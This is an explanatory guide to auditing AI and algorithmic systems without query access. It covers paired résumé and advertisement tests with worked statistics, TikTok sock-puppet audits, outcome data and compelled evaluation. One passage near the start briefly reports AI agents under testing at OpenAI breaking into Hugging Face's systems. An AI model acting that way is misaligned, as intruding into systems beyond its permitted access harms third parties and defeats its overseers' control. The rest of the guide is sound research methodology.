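# Evaluating AI systems that outsiders cannot query directly

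## What can be learned about a system without querying it

Public bodies and companies use AI systems to pick benefit claims for fraud checks, screen job applicants and choose what appears in a social media feed. AI laboratories use their own models to write and test software. Evaluating such a system means finding out how it behaves and comparing that with a standard, such as a law, a claim by the developer or an ordinary idea of fair treatment. Researchers often call this an audit, especially when outsiders do it.

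The simplest way to evaluate a model is to send it inputs of one's own choosing, read its outputs, and revise the inputs in response. The ability to do this is called query access. Black-box access is query access without any view of the model's code, its weights (the numbers set by training) or its internal activity. Anyone who types a question into a public chatbot has black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes it from grey-box access, which adds a partial view of the inner workings, and from white-box access, which exposes the whole model, including its weights.

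Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. The same training data or training method can produce many different models, so documents about either don't establish how the finished model behaves. Querying the model gives evidence about that specific model and lets the auditor test cases that have not yet come up in real life. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found in experiments that how much more an auditor needs depends on the task, but outsiders often lack even black-box access.

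### Three systems closed to queries

Starting in 2013, Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, used machine learning to give benefit applicants a risk score, and a high enough score triggered an investigation. In October 2021, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed a freedom-of-information request about the scoring. The agency refused, and according to Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, it rejected nearly all of the dozens of requests that followed over three years, on the ground that disclosure would help fraudsters evade detection. It withheld even figures it had already published in its annual reports. It did not release the code or the list of input variables. Outsiders could not submit invented applicants to the model and did not know what information each one would have to include.

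TikTok's For You feed is easier to reach because anyone can open an account, but nobody outside the company can give the recommendation model a user profile and a set of candidate videos and see how it ranks them. Researchers therefore act as users and record what the feed shows them. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes this approach as inferring a system's properties from its responses to controlled behaviour. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* describes one such project, which used a small set of Samsung phones with faked locations. Each automated account first watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one US political party, then scrolled the feed for six days while the team recorded what TikTok showed it. Of 567 attempted runs, 323 were good enough to use.

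Unreleased models are harder still for outsiders to study. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated from OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but could not query that model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They worked from what OpenAI supplied, mainly about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that models in internal-only deployment, meaning use solely inside the company that built them, also generate none of the user reports or press coverage that a public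 product does.

### Influence without query access

Someone who cannot query a model may still be able to affect its inputs. Job applicants do this when screening software reads their applications, and so do people who open an account on a video platform and start watching. A tester can do the same things as these ordinary users. This differs from query access in both the input and the output.

The tester supplies only part of what the model receives. The fraud score that Rotterdam used for welfare recipients took 315 inputs, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). These included age, neighbourhood and marital status, but also caseworkers' subjective assessments, which claimants do not write. The tester also sees only the decision, not the score behind it. Rotterdam's model produced a score between 0 and 1. If, for example, officials investigated only claimants who scored above 0.7, a trait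 that raised a claimant's score from 0.50 to 0.65 would not change the decision, so the claimant could not detect its effect.

The tester measures a whole process, of which the model is one part. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched Google for her own name and saw an advertisement falsely suggesting that she had an arrest record. She then collected the advertisements that Google served for more than 2,000 real people's names and found them up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest when the name was likely to belong to a Black person. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) gives two explanations that fit her data. Advertisers may have targeted those names on purpose, or Google's software may have favoured whichever wording drew more clicks. Her test could not distinguish between them. The harm to a person whose name an employer looks up is the same in either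 case, so testing the whole process is the right way to measure harm, but a poor way to find which component to repair.

There are other reasons why testers cannot query some systems. Real parents could claim the Swedish benefit, but a researcher who invented a sick child to test the score would be committing the offence it was meant to detect. The public had no access to the OpenAI research model.

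### Four routes to evidence

A paired test puts two applicants, messages or advertisements that differ in only one trait through the same process and compares their treatment. The tester writes both inputs and records the replies, so the evidence does not have to come from the system's owner. One pair proves little, because an employer, for example, may have filled the post between the two applications. A gap that persists over many pairs supports the claim that the trait caused the difference in treatment. In the best-known example, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

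In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run invented user accounts on a live service and record what each is shown. They choose how the accounts behave, and the platform combines that behaviour with any other data it has or infers. The researchers hold the recordings, but the platform can disrupt the test. TikTok, for example, ended some runs by flagging the accounts as bots. The recordings show what the service serves to an account with a given history in a given place. If the accounts differ in only one respect, comparing them can also support a causal claim, but only about the invented accounts, whose scrolling may not resemble any real person's.

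Outcome data are records of what a system decided or did in real people's cases and, where known, what happened afterwards. The system's owner, or a body that oversees the owner, controls these records. When Sweden's Försäkringskassan withheld its records, Lighthouse Reports obtained them by asking a supervisory agency for the dataset behind a critical 2018 report. The dataset covered 6,129 people whom Försäkringskassan investigated in 2017, 5,082 of them selected by the model and 1,047 at random. Lighthouse Reports calculated from it that, among people whose applications contained no mistakes, women were more than 1.7 times as likely as men to be flagged.

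Such records can support claims about error rates in real use, which neither kind of staged test can. They are weaker evidence about causes, since the women and men in the Swedish data, for example, may have differed in income or work history as well as sex. The National Academies' *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) identifies such unobserved differences as a central difficulty for studies of market outcomes, which a well-matched test avoids. The form in which the records are provided also matters. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits with different levels of data access and found that anonymising or thinning out individual records can sharply raise the error in measured gaps between groups.

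Compelled evaluation is testing or disclosure that the owner must permit because a regulator or court has the power to order it. The authority decides what to ask for, though the owner usually still prepares the answer. This method is suited to checking whether the owner has complied with a rule, and where the law allows an authority to order tests, it can also restore query access. In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened a case on the benefit score. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse article as one of the reasons. According to IMY's decision, Försäkringskassan replied on 5 September that it had used a machine-learning risk profile and had taken it out of use a little over a month earlier. IMY obtained this answer on the system's status in three months, after journalists' requests had been refused for three years. IMY then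 closed the case because the system was no longer running, as Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reported.

### From housing tests to lists of audit designs

These methods are older than AI. Oh and Yinger trace paired testing in housing to the 1950s, when scholars and community groups in the United States sent out matched homeseekers to see whether sellers and landlords treated them alike. The method spread in the 1960s and 1970s with fair housing laws. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) gives a later origin, crediting government economists at the Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. Tests of employers used hired actors or, as in the résumé study, invented correspondence. Letters make better matched pairs because they can be identical except for a name, which is never true of two actors.

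Sandvig and colleagues applied the audit method used in housing to internet platforms. They noted that a housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no single landlord mattered much, while an audit of a search engine is in practice an investigation of one company, which can be expected to resist. They set out five audit designs. In 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* adapted the list for regulators and expanded it to six, mainly by treating access through a programming interface (API) as a separate design.

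| Design | What the auditor does | Main weakness | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the system's code | Behaviour depends on data as well as code, and large codebases defy reading | 2014, 2021 |
| User survey ("noninvasive user audit" in 2014) | Asks users what they saw, or collects their results | Memory is unreliable, and the answers do not establish causes | 2014, 2021 |
| Scraping audit | Collects pages or results with a script | Legal risk; small changes to a site break the script | 2014, 2021 |
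| API audit | Requests data through an interface the platform provides | The platform decides what the interface offers | 2021 |
| Sock-puppet audit | Runs invented accounts | Legal risk; invented users only approximate real ones | 2014, 2021 |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits real people to use the service and report results | Cost, and a custom collection tool for each platform | 2014, 2021 |

Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design the most promising, largely for legal reasons. They thought a script posing as a user might violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking statute, while a paid human doing the same thing would not. They therefore expected sock-puppet audits, which rely on such scripts, to be unworkable in many important situations. Researchers ran them anyway, and ten years later Cen and Alur listed them among common practices. Code audits remain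 rare. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) finds that the vast majority of empirical work on platforms still infers behaviour from outputs.

Both lists sort designs by how the auditor collects data from a platform, so a welfare agency's case files or a laboratory's transcripts fit poorly in either. The Ada Lovelace Institute comes closest to covering such records when it says that regulators also need powers to obtain evidence of a company's policies, its processes and their outcomes. For any kind of system, it is more useful to start from the question to be answered and the evidence the evaluator can obtain.

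| Question | Route | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Does an applicant's name, sex or age change the response? | Paired test | An open door and many comparable decisions |
| What does a feed show to an account with a given history and location? | Sock-puppet audit | An open door: anyone can create an account |
| How often does a score wrongly flag people, and which groups bear the errors? | Outcome data | Kept records that include the result of each case, and a holder who will or must release them |
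| Does the owner comply with a rule on testing, data use or equal treatment? | Compelled evaluation | A legal power to demand documents, data or tests |
| What did a model do inside the company that built it? | Outcome data, often through compelled evaluation | Kept records, plus the company's consent or a legal power |
| How would a closed model respond to a situation that has not yet arisen? | Compelled evaluation | A legal power to order new tests on the model |

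## How to run and read a paired test

Most of the work and most of the mistakes in a paired test happen before testers send the first application, and the arithmetic afterwards is short.

### Setting up the test

The evaluator first picks the trait to vary, which the person or system making the decision must be able to perceive. Job applications rarely state an applicant's race, so testers usually signal it with a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, took names from Massachusetts birth certificates and kept those far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked 30 people per name, in public places in Chicago, what race the name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but not read that way by many people. If an employer removes names before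 a model scores the applications, a test that varies only names measures the recruiters and not the model.

Testers write two résumés that are about equally good but differ in wording and layout, because identical résumés under different names would look suspicious. They then decide at random which résumé gets which name. Bertrand and Mullainathan adapted real résumés from job-search websites. They used Boston job seekers' résumés for Chicago vacancies and vice versa, replacing the schools and employers with local ones. Because they assigned names at random, the same résumé went out sometimes under a white-sounding name and sometimes under a Black-sounding one, so neither group of names systematically got the better résumés.

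The tester should randomise the order of submission too. If applicant A always applied first, A would gain whenever an employer filled the post quickly, and the tester would mistake that advantage for the employer's preference. The two applications should go out close together, but not so close that the employer spots a pattern. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) sent most vacancies four pairs of applications, usually spacing the pairs a day or two apart.

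The evaluator then writes down what will count as better treatment. Kline and colleagues registered an analysis plan in advance. Their main outcome was whether the employer tried to reach the applicant by voicemail, e-mail or text within 30 days. In their data, employers left voicemails for applicants with white names 1.9 percentage points more often than for applicants with Black names, but the gap was only 0.2 points for e-mails and almost zero for texts. A tester who chose the measure after seeing the replies could have reported a clear gap or almost none.

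Each applicant needs a separate phone number and e-mail address so that testers can match every reply to one application. The plan also needs a rule for pairs left incomplete when a vacancy closes after only one applicant has applied. Online portals can also stop a test. Kline and colleagues lost some firms from later rounds when new technical barriers appeared on the firms' hiring sites.

### Counting the pairs

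Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 pairs of applications to 1,000 vacancies, and that these are the results:

| | B advances | B does not advance |
|---|---|---|
| **A advances** | 180 | 90 |
| **A does not advance** | 50 | 680 |

A advanced 270 times (27%) and B 230 times (23%). In 860 pairs, both applicants got the same answer, so those pairs give no evidence of a preference. The evidence comes from the other 140, called discordant pairs, in which the two applicants got different answers.

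The gross rate is the share of all pairs in which A did better, here 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. Some of those 90 would have happened without any preference for A, because a recruiter read one application on a busy morning and the other on a quiet one. The net difference subtracts the 50 pairs in which B did better, giving (90 − 50) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points. This equals the difference between A's 27% and B's 23%.

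If chance alone produced the 50 pairs that favoured B, it presumably also produced about 50 of the 90 that favoured A, so the trait decided the outcome in the remaining 40 pairs, or 4% of the 1,000. If chance played no part, the trait decided all 140 discordant pairs, or 14%: B lost an advance in 9% of pairs and A in 5%. The truth usually lies somewhere between 4% and 14%, so a report should give both figures. A net difference near zero may mean that no employer cares about the trait, or that some prefer A and others prefer B.

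The standard error of the net difference is

√(90 + 50 − (90 − 50)² / 1,000) / 1,000 = √138.4 / 1,000 ≈ 0.0118, or 1.18 points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 1.7 to 6.3 points.

McNemar's test measures how surprising the split of 90 to 50 would be if the trait made no difference. Each discordant pair would then be like a coin toss. Out of 140 tosses one expects 70 in A's favour, with a standard deviation of √140 / 2, or about 5.9. The actual count is 20 higher, which is 3.4 standard deviations. Squaring that gives McNemar's statistic, which has a simple direct formula:

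(90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) = 1,600 / 140 ≈ 11.4.

A value above 3.84 occurs by chance about one time in twenty, and a value of 11.4 or higher occurs by chance less than one time in a thousand.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If the evaluator had sent A to 1,000 employers and B to 1,000 different ones, and found the same 27% and 23%, the interval would have run from 0.2 to 7.8 points. Pairing removes the variation that comes from differences between vacancies, which is much of the variation in such an experiment.

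The same reasoning gives the number of pairs a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% level, the number is roughly 7.85 times the expected share of discordant pairs, divided by the square of the gap. With 14% discordant, detecting a gap of 4 points takes about 690 pairs, and detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 2,750. All these formulas assume that pairs are independent. If several pairs go to one employer, the analysis has to group them by employer, or it will overstate the certainty of the result.

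### Two résumé experiments

Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent four résumés to each, two stronger and two weaker, and gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. Half of the 4,870 résumés had white-sounding names, and 9.65% of these received a callback, compared with 6.45% of the rest. They estimated that a white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did.

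They also counted results by advertisement, which gives actual gross and net figures. Employers treated the two groups equally in 88% of cases, nearly always by calling no applicants back. Employers favoured white names in 8.4% of cases (111 advertisements) and Black names in 3.5% (46), a net difference of 4.9 percentage points. McNemar's formula gives (111 − 46)² / (111 + 46), or about 27, far more than chance would explain.

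That experiment sampled whichever employers happened to advertise, so it could not measure discrimination by any particular one. To do that, Kline and colleagues chose 108 large US companies and up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each, every one in a different county. They sent 83,643 applications in total. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Adjusted for other traits, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names. This relative gap is much smaller than the 50% found in 2004, mostly because these employers contacted almost three times as large a share of applicants. In percentage points, the gap was 3.2 in the 2004 experiment and 2.1 in this one.

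The gap varied widely between firms, and the fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Naming firms takes more care than estimating an average, because a 5% test applied to 108 firms that did not discriminate would still flag about five of them. Kline and colleagues therefore limited the expected share of false alarms among the flagged firms to 5%. They identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black names, of which at least 22 should be true cases. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Becker Friedman Institute, 2024) describes how they later used the data to grade the firms.

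Their results for sex show how an average can mislead. Men and women were about equally likely to hear back overall, but the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so the differences largely cancelled out in the average.

### Heckman's objection and Neumark's reply

The economist James Heckman is the best-known critic of these tests. In *Detecting Discrimination* (1998), he argued that they can find discrimination where none exists and miss it where it does exist. He began with three studies, done before the résumé experiments, in which trained Black and white testers applied for jobs in person. The last column adds McNemar's statistic, calculated from his counts.

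| City | Pairs | Both got the job | Neither | White tester only | Black tester only | McNemar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 197 | 22 | 147 | 19 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Washington | 241 | 40 | 141 | 46 | 14 | 17.1 |
| Denver | 145 | 23 | 103 | 7 | 12 | 1.3 |

Heckman stressed that employers treated the two testers alike in 75% to 87% of pairs, and wrote that "only a zealot" could see pervasive discrimination in such data. But in most of those pairs, neither tester got the job. In Washington, white testers received 86 offers, and in 46 of those cases their Black partners got no offer, a split that chance does not explain. Heckman's case is stronger for Chicago and Denver, where chance could account for the difference. In Denver, a single pair of testers produced ten of the 12 results that favoured the Black tester, which suggests the two were poorly matched.

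Sending résumés instead of people removes that problem, along with the risk that testers who know the study's purpose will act differently in interviews. A subtler problem remains, which Heckman first raised with Peter Siegelman. Suppose an employer calls applicants whose expected productivity passes a threshold, and productivity is the sum of what the résumé shows, which the tester has made equal, and what it leaves out. Suppose also that the hidden part has the same average in both groups but varies more in one. In one of Heckman's illustrations, its variance is 1 for white applicants and 2.25 for Black applicants, so the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5.

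If the résumés are weak enough to sit one unit below the threshold, an applicant passes only when the hidden part is unusually good, which happens for 16% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants. If the résumés are strong enough to sit one unit above the threshold, 84% of white applicants and 75% of Black applicants pass. The employer applies the same threshold to everyone, but the test shows a gap of nine percentage points, and its direction depends on how strong the tester made the résumés.

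Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), accepted the argument and proposed a way round it. In this model the probability of a callback is

Φ((βX + γ − c) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, X is the quality of the résumé, β is the weight employers give to quality, c is the threshold and σ is the spread of the hidden part. The last term, γ, is the penalty for belonging to the disfavoured group, and it is zero for everyone else. A test with one level of quality cannot separate γ from σ. If the tester varies quality, however, the data show how steeply callbacks rise with X in each group. That slope is β / σ. Assuming β is the same for both groups, the ratio of the slopes gives the ratio of the spreads, and the analyst can then work out γ.

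Neumark and Rich later applied the correction to earlier experiments. The housing results held up, but in about half of the labour-market cases, the estimated discrimination fell to near zero or lost statistical significance.

Neumark's correction assumes that employers give the same weight to a Black applicant's qualifications as to a white applicant's, and they may not. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for white names but only 0.5 for Black names. In Neumark's model, such a difference comes from the spread of hidden qualities, but it could just as well mean that employers discount Black applicants' credentials, which is itself unequal treatment. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the name changed the response, random assignment is enough. Heckman's objection matters for explaining why it did, and for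 judging whether the gap would be the same for stronger or weaker applicants. A simple remedy is to use several levels of applicant quality and report results for each.

### Software or recruiter

A paired test of hiring measures the combined effect of every step between the application and the phone call. Suppose one company's model passes 50% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B to a recruiter, who calls half of those passed from each group. At another company, the model passes half of each group, and the recruiter calls 50% of the remaining A applicants and 40% of the remaining B applicants. Both companies have callback rates of 25% for A and 20% for B, so outsiders who see only the calls cannot tell them apart, however many pairs they send. If a model and a recruiter are biased in opposite directions, their biases could also cancel out, and the test would show no gap.

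Many companies run their hiring sites on software from outside vendors, and Kline and colleagues found that racial gaps varied little between vendors. They concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain why some firms had larger gaps than others, though the algorithms could all have contributed a similar amount. They also found much smaller gaps at firms where callbacks came from a few central phone numbers, which suggests that the way companies organise recruitment matters. The applications went out between 2019 and 2021, before employers could have a large language model read every résumé, so the conclusion about algorithms may not hold for current screening software.

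To separate the stages, an evaluator needs the model's scores, the list of applicants it passed to the next stage, or permission to submit test cases to the model alone. Online advertising is an exception because the tester takes the place of the human decision-maker, so the test mostly measures the platform's algorithm.

### Paired advertisements

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and a budget, and the platform decides which members of that audience see the advertisement. Whenever it has space to show a user an advertisement, it holds an auction among those aimed at that user. It chooses the winner based on the bid, the advertisement's expected performance and its predicted relevance to the user, so the highest bidder can lose. The advertiser sees only a report on the audience reached, not these calculations.

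One advertisement reveals little about the algorithm. If it reaches mostly men, perhaps more men were online, or other advertisers were paying more to reach women. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, showed that the market alone can skew an audience toward men. They ran identical advertisements with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at the lowest budget and under 45% men at the highest.

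Their solution was to run two different advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. As a simple model, let the share of men among the people each advertisement reaches be m + d, where m reflects who is online and what competitors are bidding, and d is the effect of the advertisement's content on delivery. Since m is the same for both, subtracting one share from the other leaves only the difference between their values of d. The method therefore cannot show how far either advertisement departs from neutral delivery.

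Ali and colleagues targeted the same audience with advertisements for eleven kinds of job. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw advertisements for lumber jobs were 90% male and 72% white, those who saw supermarket cashier jobs were 85% female, and those who saw taxi company jobs were 75% Black. To test whether Facebook had learned these differences from users' clicks, the team made stereotypically male and female pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a white square while the image file still held the picture. When the advertisements were aimed at all US users, the audience was about 58% male for the invisible "male" pictures and about 44% male for the "female" ones. Users could not see the difference, so Facebook's software must have analyzed the images and steered the advertisements accordingly.

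A platform could still reply that lumber jobs and cashier jobs call for different qualifications, which US employment law lets advertisers take into account. To control for qualifications, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, paired ads for the same job at two employers with different workforces. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. Other pairs advertised for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. The researchers ran each pair three times on both Facebook and LinkedIn.

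Platforms report totals, not who saw which advertisement, so there are no discordant pairs to count. The auditor instead compares two proportions:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women among the n₁ and n₂ people each advertisement reached, and s is the share in both audiences combined. In one LinkedIn run, the recipients whose sex the team could infer were 233 women and 241 men for Domino's, and 232 women and 194 men for Instacart. The shares of women are 49.2% and 54.5%, and Z is about 1.6, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The formula assumes two separate groups of people, which only the platform can check, because one person may see both advertisements.

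All nine Facebook runs showed a significant skew in the same direction as the existing workforce. Eight of the nine LinkedIn runs showed no significant skew, and the ninth barely crossed the threshold. With nine tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%, so the ninth result deserves little weight. However, the LinkedIn samples were small, and in the run above a gap of less than about 6.5 points would not have reached significance. The comparison supports the claim that Facebook's skew was larger, but it does not show that LinkedIn had none.

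Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, applied the method to universities. They paired for-profit colleges that enrol many Black students with public universities that enrol few, choosing schools with online degrees and mostly undemanding admissions. With neutral pictures, the for-profit college's advertisement reached a larger share of Black users in all six runs, and the difference was significant in five. The skew grew when the team used pictures of students from the schools' own campaigns. In a further test, an advertisement for DeVry University, which had faced legal scrutiny over its recruitment, reached an audience that was 52% Black, against 44% for Colorado State University. Schools are harder to match than delivery jobs because some are more familiar to people than others, so part of the gap may reflect the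 particular colleges. The platform's choices still produced the gap, because the advertiser had asked for the same audience each time.

### When the platform does not report race or sex

Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people they reached but not their race, and LinkedIn reports neither. Both platforms report location, which Ali and colleagues used as a stand-in for race on Facebook. Using North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, they uploaded a list containing only white voters from one set of areas and only Black voters from another, so they could infer a viewer's race from the viewer's location. They repeated some tests with the areas swapped to check that the places themselves were not causing the difference. Imana and colleagues used the same method on LinkedIn, with county as a stand-in for sex. LinkedIn hid the location when a county had only one or two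 recipients, which left 31% to 44% of recipients unclassified in the runs they tabulated.

Few US states publish voters' race, so in most states auditors have to infer it, usually from surname and neighbourhood. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) checked a common version of this method against North Carolina's records. At one setting, 47% of the people it labelled Black were white, and 14% of those it labelled white were Black. Imana and colleagues proved that, under their model of ad delivery, such errors never create a false skew but always make a real one look smaller.

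Errors in inferred race dilute the measured difference. If a share f of the "Black" list is white and a share g of the "white" list is Black, then, leaving other groups aside, the measured difference in delivery rates is the true difference multiplied by 1 − f − g. With f at 47% and g at 14%, the multiplier is about 0.4, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 4. An auditor who finds a skew using inferred race can therefore trust its direction, but a real skew may go undetected. Imana and colleagues offer a correction that estimates the true counts from the known error rates. It worked in simulations, but the error rates must come from a population similar to the one in the audit.

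### What changed at Meta and in the law

The paired advertisements contributed to a US Department of Justice lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's owner. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed to build what it calls a Variance Reduction System. The system compares the mix of sexes and estimated races in an advertisement's audience with the mix in the audience for all advertisements shown to the targeted users over the previous 30 days. If the two diverge, it adjusts the bids that Meta places on the advertiser's behalf. Meta introduced it for housing in January 2023 and for employment and credit later that year. It does not cover education advertisements such as those in the university tests, which ran between April 2023 and April 2024. The job-ad results from 2019 and 2021 therefore describe an older system, and an auditor would have to repeat the tests before applying the results to Facebook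 today.

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, a practice that harms one group more whatever its intent. A résumé test in which only the name differs is evidence of disparate treatment. Imana and colleagues presented their education results as evidence of disparate impact, because under that doctrine the auditor need not show why the skew arose and the platform has to justify it. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Workers can still sue on that ground, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the employment discrimination law, in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The order affects education more. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private plaintiffs cannot bring disparate-impact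 claims under Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes, so those cases depend on the government.

### Whether a tester can sue

To bring a case in a US federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means an injury of their own that the court can remedy. A defendant can argue that a tester lost nothing because the tester never wanted the apartment or job. The Supreme Court rejected that argument for housing in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). A company near Richmond, Virginia, told Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, that it had no apartments available, but told a white tester that it did. The Fair Housing Act forbids giving any person false information about availability because of race. The Court held that the lie itself injured Coleman, even if she expected it and never intended to rent. The white tester had no such claim, having been told the truth.

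In *Havens*, the Supreme Court also let the fair-housing group that ran the test sue over the drain on its resources. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court called *Havens* an unusual case and declined to extend it, which makes it harder for organisations to sue on the basis of what their own testing cost them.

The legal position in employment is less clear. Neumark wrote in 2012 that US courts let organisations file claims based on such tests. Kline and colleagues called the question unresolved in 2022, though both cited the same 1996 guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. A federal appeals court let job testers sue under Title VII in *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), but its rulings bind only the federal courts of Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

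Those cases involved real people who applied in person. When an employer ignores an invented résumé, no real applicant is injured, so the large automated tests best suited to screening software are also the hardest to take to court. Kline and colleagues doubted that their statistics alone would win a Title VII case, and thought they would be more useful for helping agencies decide whom to investigate. The EEOC does not need a victim to come forward, because its commissioners can file charges themselves. They filed about 13 a year between 2016 and 2019.

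## How to run a sock-puppet audit

A paired test of employers produces one decision per applicant, but a social media feed contains hundreds of recommendations, each of which depends partly on what the account has already watched. A tester therefore has to give every invented account a viewing history before comparing their feeds. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) illustrates each step. The researchers used phones to test whether accounts with Republican and Democratic viewing histories received equally partisan feeds. In 323 usable runs over 27 weeks, they recorded more than 280,000 recommendations.

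### Creating the accounts

Each week the team opened 21 accounts, three for each of seven conditions. Six conditions combined Democratic or Republican viewing with a location in New York, Texas or Georgia. The seventh used accounts in Georgia with no political viewing, to show what a newcomer would see. Every account had a random combination of common American names and an age between 22 and 24, which kept names and ages similar across the groups.

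TikTok can recognise a user by device, network address and location as well as by login, so the team gave each account its own phone. It set the phone's GPS position and network address to match the account's assigned state before installing the app. It ran its own servers to disguise the phones' locations, because TikTok might have recognised the addresses of commercial services that do the same. At the end of the week it reset every phone to factory settings and started again with new accounts.

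Each extra condition needs more phones, and more phones running at once are easier to detect. The team therefore dropped its plan for non-political accounts in New York and Texas. *The DSA's Blind Spot* had similar limits. It covered four topics in one location for ten days, and its automated accounts needed continuous monitoring.

### Conditioning an account and checking that it worked

Conditioning means giving an account a chosen history. Ibrahim and colleagues searched TikTok for words such as "Trump" and "Biden" and compiled a list of 54 partisan channels. They paired Democratic with Republican channels that had similar numbers of followers and likes, so that one group of accounts would not be conditioned on more popular channels than the other. Each account watched up to 50 recent videos from each of eight channels, one minute per video, and was then left idle for 24 hours.

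Even after matching, the two sides differed in the kinds of creators they included. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office-holders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. If TikTok groups users by the kind of creator they watch, some of the later difference between feeds could come from creator type rather than party.

An auditor also cannot assume that watching videos will change the feed. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, examined whether TikTok shows left-leaning and right-leaning users different comments under the same video. In a pilot, their accounts passively watched many partisan videos, but their recommendations then showed no meaningful political personalisation. Yan and Wu next had each account search by name for five partisan channels a day, such as Fox News or MSNBC, and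 watch ten videos from each, for three days. They suggest that this worked because users state an interest directly when they search, whereas watch time is a noisy signal.

They checked the result of the training before collecting any comments. Playing a recommended video would have altered the account's history, so they requested lists of recommendations from TikTok's servers and closed each session before anything played. This gave them about 60 videos per account, which they labelled by hand. An account passed if more than 35% of its videos were political and more of them leaned toward its assigned side than toward the other. Seventeen of the 20 accounts passed, four of them only after one or two extra days of training. On average, 45% of the videos recommended to the left-leaning accounts leaned left and 5% leaned right. For the right-leaning accounts, 41% leaned right and 6% leaned left.

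Without this check, Yan and Wu might have compared accounts that TikTok was treating alike and wrongly concluded that comments were not personalised. But excluding the accounts that fail means the results apply only to users whose politics TikTok has detected.

The accounts in the *Nature* study also only watched videos, but their conditioning worked. Political recommendations jumped immediately afterwards, and each partisan group received more of its side's content than the non-political accounts did. The *Nature* team used the phone app, while Yan and Wu used the website, and the two studies used different videos. Neither team tested which difference mattered, so an auditor should check that conditioning worked in every new set-up.

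The platform's records offer a second check. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, used European data protection law to request the data TikTok held about their invented accounts. The files suggested that in some tests TikTok had not taken the accounts' likes and follows into consideration. The follow button on the website did not seem to work even for accounts that were not automated. A script can log a click as successful when the platform never counted it, and an auditor who relied on that log would conclude that following has no effect.

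### Recording and labelling what the accounts see

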